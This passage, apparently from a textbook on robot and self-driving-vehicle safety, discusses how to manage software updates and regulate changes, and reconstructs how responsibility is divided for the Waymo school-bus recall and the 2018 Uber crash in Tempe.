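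The manufacturer freezes a version by keeping an exact copy of it, and can still repair the fleet. If a copy takes up 20 GB and the manufacturer releases two versions a month, a year's versions take up 480 GB, which costs about $10 a month to store in the cloud. The escrow agent that holds the recordings could hold these copies too. Old software may not run on new hardware, so the manufacturer should also keep a working computer of each type.

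Engineers have to be able to search the data list by model and by clip. After an accident, an engineer can look for the clips that taught the network to mistake a scooter for a bin. The engineer can then find every other model trained on the 400 mislabelled clips, including models in products that have not had an accident yet. If someone asks the operator to delete footage of them, the list should show that the clip existed, which models used it and when the operator deleted it.

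Engineers should state what a new version may change, and what tests it must pass, before they train it. For example, they might state that version 4.3 may change how the robot recognises scooters, but not its speed limit, its braking or the monitor's settings. It must detect at least 98% of the scooters in the test set and miss no more pedestrians than version 4.2 did. An engineer who sets the pass mark after seeing the results will be tempted to choose one that the new version has already met.

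Recordings of past incidents are useful for both training and testing, but the same recording should not be used for both. A network trained on the recording of the scooter accident may recognise that scooter and still miss the next one. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines test data as data that the algorithm never sees during training and that should generally come from different sites. Robot makers could find this definition useful too. A robot maker with only 30 serious incidents might train on 15, test on the other 15 and stage variations of them on a closed course.

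Rolling back an update needs rehearsal, because the old software may not be able to read the new map. The depot manager should be able to withdraw a new version without asking head office. But returning to the old version also restores its faults, so sometimes it is better to narrow the operating domain, for example by keeping the robots off hills until the next release.

### What a clean trial shows

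Suppose a new version has a fault that occurs once in 10,000 trips, and the manufacturer first tries the version on 20 robots that each make 20 trips a day. If trips are independent and each has a chance p of the fault, the chance of seeing no fault in n trips is (1 − p)^n.

| Trips in the trial | Chance that no fault occurs | Length of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 2.5 days |
| 10,000 | 37% | 25 days |
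| 30,000 | 5% | 75 days |

A clean trial of 1,000 trips is almost no evidence against a fault that occurs once in 10,000 trips. To rule out a fault rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, the manufacturer needs about 3/p clean trips, which is 30,000 for this fault. If the true rate were one in 10,000 or higher, a trial of 30,000 trips would be clean at most 5% of the time. If the fault occurs once during the trial, the manufacturer needs about 47,000 trips for the same confidence. After release to 1,000 robots that together make 20,000 trips a day, the fault would occur about twice a day.

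Trips can also be the wrong thing to count. If one trip in 200 involves a guide dog, 30,000 trips include about 150 such encounters. Even if all 150 go well, the manufacturer can rule out only failure rates of 2% or higher per encounter. A summer trial provides no evidence about how the system performs in frost, however many trips it includes.

A small release is still worthwhile because it exposes common faults while they can affect only 20 robots. To catch rare faults, the manufacturer has to rely on replays, simulation and staged tests before release, and on watching the whole fleet closely afterwards.

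### Two ways to regulate changes

A maker of medical devices must generally apply to the FDA again if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It can instead get such changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The maker can then make the listed changes without another application. The FDA says the plan should describe the planned changes, assess their benefits and risks, and include a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with the criteria they must meet in testing.

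If a maker doesn't follow its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can have it seized. Instead of using the plan, the maker may apply for a change in the ordinary way. The labelling should tell users that updates may alter how the device performs. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, governs software updates to road vehicles. An approval authority examines the manufacturer's process for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer assesses whether the change affects anything the authority approved, such as the brakes or the automated lane-keeping system. If it does, the manufacturer must consult the authority before releasing the update; otherwise, it can release the update and keep a record of its reasoning.

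The regulation also provides for a software identification number, the RXSWIN, for each approved system. The X stands for the number of the regulation that covers the system, so R157SWIN identifies the approved software for automated lane-keeping. Anyone with suitable equipment can read the RXSWIN through the vehicle's standard diagnostic port. It changes only when an update requires a new or extended approval, so two cars with the same RXSWIN may run slightly different software. To find the exact versions, an investigator needs the manufacturer's register, which must list the software covered by each RXSWIN before and after every update, with data for checking that nobody has altered the software.

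If the delivery robot came under rules like these, the differences would look roughly like this:

| Change | Medical-device model | Regulation 156 model |
|---|---|---|
| Larger lettering on the customer's screen | No new approval | No new approval |
| Retraining the network to recognise scooters | No new approval if the plan lists it and the new version passes | New approval if it affects an approved system |
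| Working below 3°C for the first time | New approval | New approval |
| An urgent repair that nobody foresaw | New approval if it could significantly affect safety | New approval if it affects an approved system |

The medical-device model gives makers more freedom to retrain, as long as they can predict what they will want to change. Regulation 156 is better for tracking what is installed. It also requires a vehicle to restore its previous software version, or enter a safe state, when a wireless update fails. This protects against an interrupted installation, but not against an update that installs correctly and makes the vehicle drive badly.

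Federal law in the United States requires neither kind of approval for a robotaxi's software. The maker certifies its own vehicles and must recall them if it finds a safety defect. In a software recall, such as Cruise's in 2023, the maker usually files a public report and releases a new version, which it can install without taking the cars to a garage.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

A software update introduced the fault that led to Waymo's school-bus recall. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the red lights were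 flashing or the stop arm was out. The repair made staying still for the bus take priority over getting out of its way.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
| 17 October | The federal vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, opens an evaluation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves an urgent repair |
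| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the repair in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote assistant wrongly clears it |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the repair was adequate |

The August release combined a new prediction method with an old rule about priority vehicles. Engineers who tested the predictions alone might have seen only an improvement. Replaying earlier encounters with school buses through the whole system would have been more likely to expose the fault, although Waymo's report doesn't describe the tests the company ran before release.

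Overall safety figures would not have exposed the fault either. When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That figure could stay excellent while the cars got worse at one rare task. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, a fault that occurred once in a million miles would have appeared about twice a week.

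Waymo's own monitoring found the first case, but the last car wasn't repaired until 56 days after that case. The fault first appeared with the August release, so going back to the previous version should have removed it. Doing so might have brought back other problems, and the recall report doesn't mention whether Waymo considered it.

For two later faults, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive before a software repair was ready. It had declined to do this around Austin's school buses. After cars drove into standing water, Waymo tightened their weather limits and updated their maps by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA's recall letter. It also restricted freeway driving after cars entered closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA letter.

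Every car already had the school-bus fix when Waymo decided on the recall, so the recall led to no further repairs, but it produced a public account of the cause, the dates and the affected releases. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, had asked Waymo whether it had developed a fix and planned to file a recall for it.

### What happened after the repair

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses, but not every case shows that the repair failed. The district reported five incidents in November, according to Reuters' *US probes reports Waymo self-driving cars illegally passed school buses 19 times* (2025). Waymo was still installing the repair until November 17, so some of those cars may have had the old software. To tell whether the repair failed, an investigator needs the software version in each car, not only the date of the incident.

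The recall report linked 12 citations to the fault, all from before the installation was complete. An assistant chief of the district's police department told Texas Tribune (2026) that the district had issued 25 tickets between August and March 2026. The other 13 may reflect different faults as well as failures of the repair. In December, Waymo collected data on the district's buses, apparently to help its cars recognise and respond to the signals. School Transportation News reports that the district supplied seven buses and Waymo two cars. Waymo therefore seems to have been working on recognition as well as the fault described in the recall report, which was that cars stopped for a bus and then set off too soon.

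The January case had yet another cause, at least in part, and fixing the rule about blocking buses would not necessarily have prevented the assistant's wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating a car that passed a bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The Board had not announced a probable cause for any of these cases by late 2026.

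*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that NHTSA's November query covers nearly three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair was complete. It will also examine what caused the later incidents, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). This is a serious concern, but opening a query does not mean the agency has found that the repair failed.

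The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the rate rose or fell. If there were 16 incidents in the two months before the repair and 22 in the eleven months after it, most would have come after the repair, but the monthly average would have fallen from eight to two. Even that comparison wouldn't account for changes in fleet size.

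Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March. This could reflect a real improvement, but it is weak evidence because a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and most school buses don't run in the summer. The number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus would be much better evidence.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for the figures needed to work this out, including how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked for the software version at each incident, the versions before and after each relevant change, whether Waymo had withdrawn the old version, and any related changes planned for the next 120 days. A builder could use these questions as a template for its own release log, since answering them from memory after an accident would be much harder.

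### Sharing lessons despite the fear of liability

The district's police official complained that ticketed human drivers tend not to reoffend, but "the Waymos were not learning". A company can correct its whole fleet with one update, but its competitors won't know to correct their cars unless someone tells them about the problem. Another robotaxi maker might have a similar rule about priority vehicles and be about to change its prediction software.

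In 1974, airlines had no established way to pass safety warnings to each other's pilots. That December, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

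The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA runs the system instead of the Federal Aviation Administration because NASA has no power to punish the people who report. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, subject to conditions such as a clean recent record, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

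Robot makers have a different fear, that their warnings to competitors will be used against them in court. If a manufacturer warns competitors that its robots mistake scooters for shadows, and one of its robots then hits a child on a scooter, the family's lawyer can use the warning to show that the manufacturer knew about the problem. US federal courts generally don't allow a claimant to use a later repair as proof that a product was defective, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. That rule would not cover a warning sent before the accident. The warning could also help the family win punitive damages. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise the manufacturer not to send it.

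Protected reporting would reduce this fear, but the comparison with pilots is imperfect. Protecting pilots is reasonable because their reports often reveal mistakes that nobody else would have discovered. A robot maker already has the recording, and protecting that recording from every use could help the company hide a defect it should repair. Removing names may not work either, because if only two companies run robots in a city, each will know who sent the report.

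It would make sense to protect people who report problems and require companies to share information about faults. Remote assistants, depot staff and engineers could report mistakes and near misses to an independent body without fear of dismissal. The city's permit could require every operator to send that body a short description of each serious fault within 30 days, including the street layout, what the software got wrong and how the manufacturer repaired it. Legislators could then bar claimants from using the description as evidence of fault, but still let them use the trip record, the software versions and the test results.

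## Reconstructing an incident and dividing responsibility

After a serious accident, an investigator has to establish what happened before anyone can fairly decide who should answer for it. An inquiry that starts by looking for someone to blame is likely to settle on whoever was nearest the machine. A safer order has six steps:

1. Secure the record. Take the machine out of service, freeze its software and memory, and ask everyone else who may hold evidence to keep it, including phone companies and shops with cameras.
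2. Build one timeline. Convert every source to the same clock, and compare sources where they overlap.
3. Separate the stages. For each moment, establish what the sensors delivered, what the software believed, what it decided and what the machine did.
4. Run counterfactual tests. These ask whether the harm would have occurred had one party or component behaved differently.
5. Compare conduct with assigned duties. The duty table from before the first trip shows who had agreed to do what.
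6. Divide responsibility. Keep causation, blame and liability apart, because each can fall on a different party.

The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a good case for practising these steps because investigators published the car's record of the last seconds before impact.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own driving system. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

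The investigators combined data from Uber's driving system, the dashboard cameras, the car's original Volvo computers and the streaming services on Vasquez's phone. The Volvo computers held only 8 to 15 seconds of data, but their record of the car's motion matched Uber's. This was a valuable check because Uber had supplied most of the other data.

The first, second and fourth columns below come from the NTSB. The distances come from the NTSB's measurements and the recorded speeds, and the last column is calculated from them.

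| Seconds before impact | Speed | Distance left | What the software believed | Steady braking needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | 107 m | A vehicle, outside the car's path | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | 99 m | An unknown object, standing still | 2.0 m/s² |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | 74 m | A vehicle travelling along the next lane | 2.7 m/s² |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | 50 m | A bicycle, standing still | 4.0 m/s² |
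| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | 28 m | An unknown object, standing still and partly in the car's lane | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | 22 m | A bicycle in the car's path, and an emergency | 8.5 m/s² |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | 3.6 m | The same | 46 m/s² |

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

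The sensing stage worked. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system reported no sensor failures. The problems began at the interpretation stage. In just the interval from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds before the impact, the software switched its classification of her several times between "vehicle" and "other".

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software ignored an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's class. It needed at least two positions to work out how something was moving, so after each change it treated Herzberg as standing still. When a label lasted long enough for the software to build a new track, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not programmed it to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. At a walking pace of 1.5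 metres per second, she would have covered about four metres, roughly the width of a lane, in the last 2.6 seconds, so a few stored positions would have shown where she was going.

The decision stage then made things worse. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the object, the direction Herzberg was walking. By 1.2 seconds, this plan no longer worked and the software recognised an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that increased by more than 5 m/s² per second.

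In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second so that a false alarm could clear or the driver could take over. It did not alert Vasquez when the delay began. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking would not have prevented it, so the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently, 0.2 seconds before impact.

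### What different braking would have done

The first counterfactual test starts at 1.2 seconds, with the car travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and 22 metres away. If it had braked at a constant 7 m/s², its speed v at the point of impact would follow from

v² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22

This gives about 8 m/s, or 18 mph, instead of 39. But Uber's software could not brake at 7 m/s² immediately. Under its limit on how fast braking could build up, the car would have been braking at only 5t after t seconds, so that

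speed = 19.3 − 2.5t²

distance = 19.3t − 5t³/6

The car would have covered the 22 metres in about 1.2 seconds and hit her at 15.6 m/s, or 35 mph. The same method can test each of Uber's rules separately:

| Change to the software | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None | 39 mph |
| Remove only the one-second wait | About 39 mph, because the software would still refuse to brake hard |
| Keep the wait, but then brake at 7 m/s² to soften the crash | About 37 mph |
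| Brake at once, with the build-up limit of 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph |
| Brake at once, with the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later | About 24 mph |
| Brake at once at a constant 7 m/s² | About 18 mph |
| Brake at once with the full force of the brakes, about 9 m/s² | The car stops about a metre short |

The drop from 39 to 18 mph shows the combined effect of three choices: waiting a second, not braking when braking could only soften a crash, and limiting how fast the braking could build up. The difference between 18 and 35 mph is due to the build-up limit alone. The last row shows the effect of the 7 m/s² cap, since police tests found that the car could brake harder than that on this road.

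These calculations assume that the brakes respond instantly, that Vasquez does nothing and that Herzberg stays at the point of impact. But braking at 7 m/s² would have delayed the car by about 0.4 seconds, enough for Herzberg to walk another 60 centimetres, so the car might have struck her a glancing blow or missed her. The car was also already slowing at about 1 m/s² for a planned turn, and including this lowers the 35 mph figure to about 31 mph. It is not possible to tell from these figures whether Herzberg would have survived.

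### Earlier chances to prevent the crash

Gentler braking would have been enough if the software had detected the danger sooner. Within its own limits of 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for jerk, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so the software had to identify the emergency about 2.2 seconds before impact, only a second earlier than it did. If it had kept Herzberg's track and predicted her path 2.6 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped about eight metres short of her. Discarding the track was therefore a more important failure than anything in the last 1.2 seconds.

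Uber replayed the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed. The new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. But Uber had changed several things at once, so the replay cannot show which change produced this result.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with this braking on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, which the NTSB gives as the highest speed at which the system could deal with pedestrians. But a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation,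 supports Volvo's finding. A similar car either avoided a moving dummy with a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash too. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and the NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds could have stopped in time. That estimate seems cautious, since the car would have needed only about 22 of the remaining 36 metres to stop.

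After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. If it had sounded after three seconds, Vasquez would have heard it three seconds before the impact and had about 1.8 seconds to start braking fully. Drivers in earlier takeover studies took 2.7 seconds on average, so the chime might have come too late for this glance. But seven of her glances in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds, and a chime during the first might have made her put the phone away.

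### Structural causal models

Testing one change at a time can mislead an investigator. Either removing the one-second wait or allowing the car to brake to soften a crash would have changed almost nothing by itself. An investigator who tested only those two changes separately might conclude that neither rule mattered. A structural causal model helps an investigator test changes in combination.

Each variable the model explains has an equation showing how it depends on others, as in the earlier model of a robot's sensor readings and beliefs. In a diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second.

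To run a counterfactual test, the investigator replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value, leaves the other equations alone and recalculates. Suppose worn brake pads make a delivery robot stop slowly and also turn on a warning lamp. The lamp and the slow stops always occur together in the records, so their correlation does not show whether the lamp affects braking. If the investigator sets the lamp to "off" in the model, the robot still stops slowly, because the model has no arrow from the lamp to the brakes. Setting the pads to "new" makes the robot stop quickly and turns the lamp off.

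In *Designing Accountable Systems*, Kacianka and Pretschner (2021) built such a model of the Tempe crash. In their simplest version, every variable is true or false, and the car avoids the pedestrian if Uber's software, Volvo's emergency brake or the safety driver changes its path. They compare three designs. If the driver can take over at any time, or if the machine moderates the driver's input, the driver and Uber can both affect the outcome, so it's unclear which of them is accountable. If the driver has no influence, only Uber is left to hold accountable. They add that a company might still want to keep a person in the car because this blurs its own accountability, which is how a moral crumple zone can arise.

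Their model has a flaw that shows how much depends on the choice of variables. It uses one variable for Uber's influence on both its own software and Volvo's brake. Whenever Uber switches off Volvo's brake in the model, Uber's software avoids the pedestrian. The model therefore can't represent what actually happened, which is that Uber switched off the brake and its software also failed. The remedy is to give each decision its own variable:

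avoided = S or (V and L) or D

collision = H and not avoided

In Tempe, Volvo had fitted a working emergency brake, but Uber had turned it off. Neither Uber's software nor the driver reacted in time when Herzberg crossed. The collision would have been prevented if the software had reacted in time, if the driver had reacted in time, if Uber had left the brake on, or if Herzberg had not crossed there.

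### Finding what the log should contain

Kacianka and Pretschner also use these diagrams to express accountability. Under one definition, by the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, an agent has to explain its conduct to a principal, who can impose a sanction if it refuses. In the diagram, one arrow must lead from the agent's action to the effect, perhaps through a machine, and another from the action to the principal. A builder chooses the event of concern, lists the people and companies that could answer for it, and looks for this pattern. If it is missing, the design has to change. None of the three Tempe designs includes a principal, so the builder would have to add one, such as a regulator, and make sure the evidence reaches it.

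The same diagram shows what to log. In Tempe, Uber's decisions affected both its own software and Volvo's emergency braking system. If a car stops in time, an investigator can't measure the software's contribution without knowing whether Volvo's system was enabled, so the log must contain either the state of that system or Uber's setting for it. The builder can justify leaving out variables that don't influence the outcome, and doing so saves storage and protects privacy.

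In the Tempe crash, the inward-facing camera showed Vasquez looking down, but not what she was looking at. The NTSB concluded from the streaming service's records that she was watching a television programme on her phone. According to Fox News, her lawyers said that while the programme was playing, she was looking at a messaging app that Uber's staff used. If they were right, part of the distraction came from her work, and Uber would bear more of the blame.

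The other gap concerns Uber's supervision. Its managers said they occasionally checked videos of drivers, but they recorded a check only when they found an offence, so nobody could establish how often they had checked. A log of every check, including those that found nothing, would have shown this.

### Degree of responsibility

A causal model can show who contributed to an outcome, but not how much. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure. If A is a cause of B, its degree of responsibility is

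1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before B depended on A alone. If A is not a cause, the degree is zero.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5. Changing any one of the six winning votes would reverse the result, so k = 0 and each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes have to change before changing any one vote would reverse the result, so k = 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

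Uber's three braking rules resemble the 11–0 election because changing any one of them alone would not have changed the outcome, defined here as the car hitting Herzberg at more than 30 mph. The one-second wait, the refusal to soften a crash and the build-up limit were each enough to produce it. Two rules have to change before the third makes a difference, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3.

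The failures of the software and the driver, and Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's brake, are more like the 6–5 election. If the simulations are right, correcting any one of them would have prevented the collision, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Herzberg's decision to cross also has a degree of 1. Volvo's decision to fit the brake has a degree of zero, because removing the brake would not have prevented the collision. Switching off the brake was decisive in 17 of Volvo's 20 variations, so its expected degree is 0.85 if the variations are equally likely.

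These numbers are not percentages of blame and do not have to add up to 1. A jury dividing compensation, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*, needs shares that add up to 100%, which this formula cannot supply. The formula is useful because it prevents each party from escaping responsibility by pointing out that the others also failed.

The measure is also useful before an accident. Chockler and Halpern note that no single component of a fault-tolerant system should have a high degree of responsibility for the outcome. If a test car has an attentive driver, an attentive second person and a working emergency brake, and any one of them could prevent a crash, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for the car's safety. Uber had removed the second person and switched off Volvo's emergency brake, so whenever Uber's software failed, the driver's degree of responsibility rose to 1.

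Blame also depends on what people knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what someone believed before acting. Suppose a shift manager sends out a delivery robot and thinks there is a 10% chance that its brakes are too weak to prevent a collision. If the manager's decision is the only one that would matter when the brakes are weak, the manager's degree of blame is 0.1. If that morning's reports should have raised the estimate to 80%, a lawyer could argue for 0.8. The formula doesn't specify which belief should count, and it leaves out intentions and available alternatives. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) also point out that causal responsibility does not automatically imply blame or legal responsibility.

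### Comparing conduct with duties

Uber had not published a duty table, but its procedures, state law and the NTSB's findings provide most of one.

| Party | Duty or expectation | What the evidence shows | Would better conduct have prevented the crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Watch the road and take over in an emergency | She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving | Very probably |
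| Uber, as designer | Manage risks it could foresee | It trained drivers to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, but did not design its software for them | Very probably |
| Uber, as employer | Enforce its ban on phones | It had cameras but rarely checked the videos | Probably |
| Volvo | No specific duty identified by the NTSB | It let Uber's system switch off its emergency braking | Probably, if the brake had stayed on |
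| Arizona | Oversee testing on its roads | It did not review companies' safety plans before testing began | Uncertain |
| Herzberg | Give way to vehicles when crossing away from a crosswalk | She crossed in front of the car, and drugs may have impaired her judgement | Yes |

Vasquez meets the test for responsibility because she had information (a clear view), time (two to four seconds to react) and power (a working brake pedal). Uber would have been largely responsible for a brief lapse, since people are poor at watching reliable machines. But she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and had once looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

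Uber had months to act, while Vasquez had seconds. In the autumn of 2017, it cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, so it knew that the rule alone did not work. It had no safety department, and the head of operations acted as safety manager with no experience in that field. Uber and Volvo had thought their systems were incompatible because the radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could receive conflicting commands, but they solved both problems by December 2018.

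Vasquez deserves blame for how she behaved, but Uber probably deserves more. It knew about the danger for longer, had more ways to reduce it, and had removed two safeguards that might have made up for her inattention.

### Why the official answers differ

The NTSB found that the crash probably happened because Vasquez, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision and failure to deal with complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to the company's safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as factors. By law, the agency investigates to prevent accidents and doesn't assign blame, and nobody can use its report as evidence in a civil claim for damages. It addressed its six recommendations to Uber, the federal vehicle safety regulator, Arizona and an association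 of state licensing officials, because those bodies could prevent another crash. None of the recommendations concerned Vasquez.

Prosecutors had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime they could prove. The Yavapai County Attorney took the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before (Polk, 2019), on a public safety campaign (Jones Day, 2019). Polk's letter announcing the decision found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons. Outsiders can only guess why, but it may have been difficult to prove that a company whose failings were spread across many people had the state of mind that a crime requires. The letter also recommended that police look further into Vasquez's conduct, according to Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019).

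*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The charge does not require proof that the defendant caused a death, so the plea did not establish how much Vasquez had contributed to this one.

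Because Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019), no civil jury divided responsibility either. The NTSB named four parties in its account of the causes, while the criminal case ended with one conviction. These results are consistent, but someone who knew only about the conviction could easily conclude that the crash was entirely Vasquez's fault.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers argue that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does, an argument Andreas Matthias set out in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). In this argument, people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know how it will behave and control it. A machine that learns can change its behaviour in ways that neither its maker nor its user can predict, so neither has enough control to be responsible. The machine cannot be responsible either. Society therefore has to give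 up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

Robert Sparrow made a similar case about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose a weapon attacks soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and the officer who deployed it did not choose this one. Punishing the weapon would be meaningless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths.

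One reply is that people who release an unpredictable machine are responsible for taking that risk, just as someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even without knowing which child it would bite. Sparrow considers holding the commanding officer responsible on these grounds, but thinks this becomes less fair as the machine's choices depend less on the officer's orders. Sven Nyholm replies in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that people set and supervise the goals self-driving cars pursue, so the cars' actions are better understood as part of a collaboration in which people are in charge.

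*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) separates four questions that may have no clear answer: who deserves blame, who can explain what happened, which officials must answer to the public, and who has a duty to prevent future harm. A company could close one gap without closing the others. For example, better records make an accident easier to explain but don't give anyone the job of preventing the next one.

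Several parties were responsible for the Tempe crash, although the courts punished only one, so the case doesn't show a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. Engineers wrote the rules that discarded the track and delayed the braking, and managers chose to have only one person in the car. They could have predicted the effects of these decisions without knowing how a neural network would behave. The changing classification comes closest to a gap, because perhaps nobody could have predicted it for this particular woman and bicycle. But the NTSB considered such errors normal in a system under development, and Uber could have planned for them.

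A real gap in responsibility would require a more unusual case, such as a delivery robot that hurts someone in a way no reasonable person could have foreseen, even though its builder tested it thoroughly and everyone did their duty. Nobody would deserve blame, but the same is true when a brake fails because of a defect its supplier could not have discovered. The law can still make someone pay, and the builder still has a duty to find out what happened. However, companies may call an accident unforeseeable before anyone has checked whether it was.

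### Where the method reaches its limits

When several causes are each enough to produce the harm, their degree of responsibility depends on how the investigator groups them. Uber's three braking rules have a degree of 1/3 each, but combined into one variable, "braking policy", they have a degree of 1. A company could therefore reduce every figure by splitting its decision into smaller parts. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) partly solves this by defining the blame of a group before apportioning it among the members. In the Tempe case, investigators would assess Uber as a whole before asking which of its teams made which decision. Investigators should also publish their variables so that others can check whether a different grouping changes the answer.

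Responsibility is harder to divide when norms are disputed. Kacianka and Pretschner call a party responsible if the harm would not have happened had it acted normally, but people disagree about what is normal. Herzberg broke Arizona law by crossing where she did, and signs told pedestrians to use the crosswalk. However, the central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a path, which the city later replaced with rocks, and Uber's drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Herzberg acted abnormally if the law defines normal conduct, but if ordinary behaviour defines it, Uber acted abnormally by testing a car that could not anticipate such a crossing. Both norms can apply at once, since Arizona law also required drivers to take care to avoid pedestrians. Halpern's later paper, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), builds normality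 into the definition of cause, but someone still has to decide which norm to use.

Uber's record shows when the software changed Herzberg's label, but not why its neural network produced each label. An investigator with the original software and sensor data could remove the bicycle from the laser readings, run the network again and see whether the labels settle on "pedestrian". If they do, the bicycle contributed to the confusion in this case. But the test would not show whether the training data included too few people pushing bicycles or the network had learned to rely on some irrelevant detail. To find out, the investigator would need to obtain the training data and retrain the network with more such examples. The retrained network might still label this scene correctly for an unrelated reason, so the investigator should also test it on many other people pushing bicycles at night.
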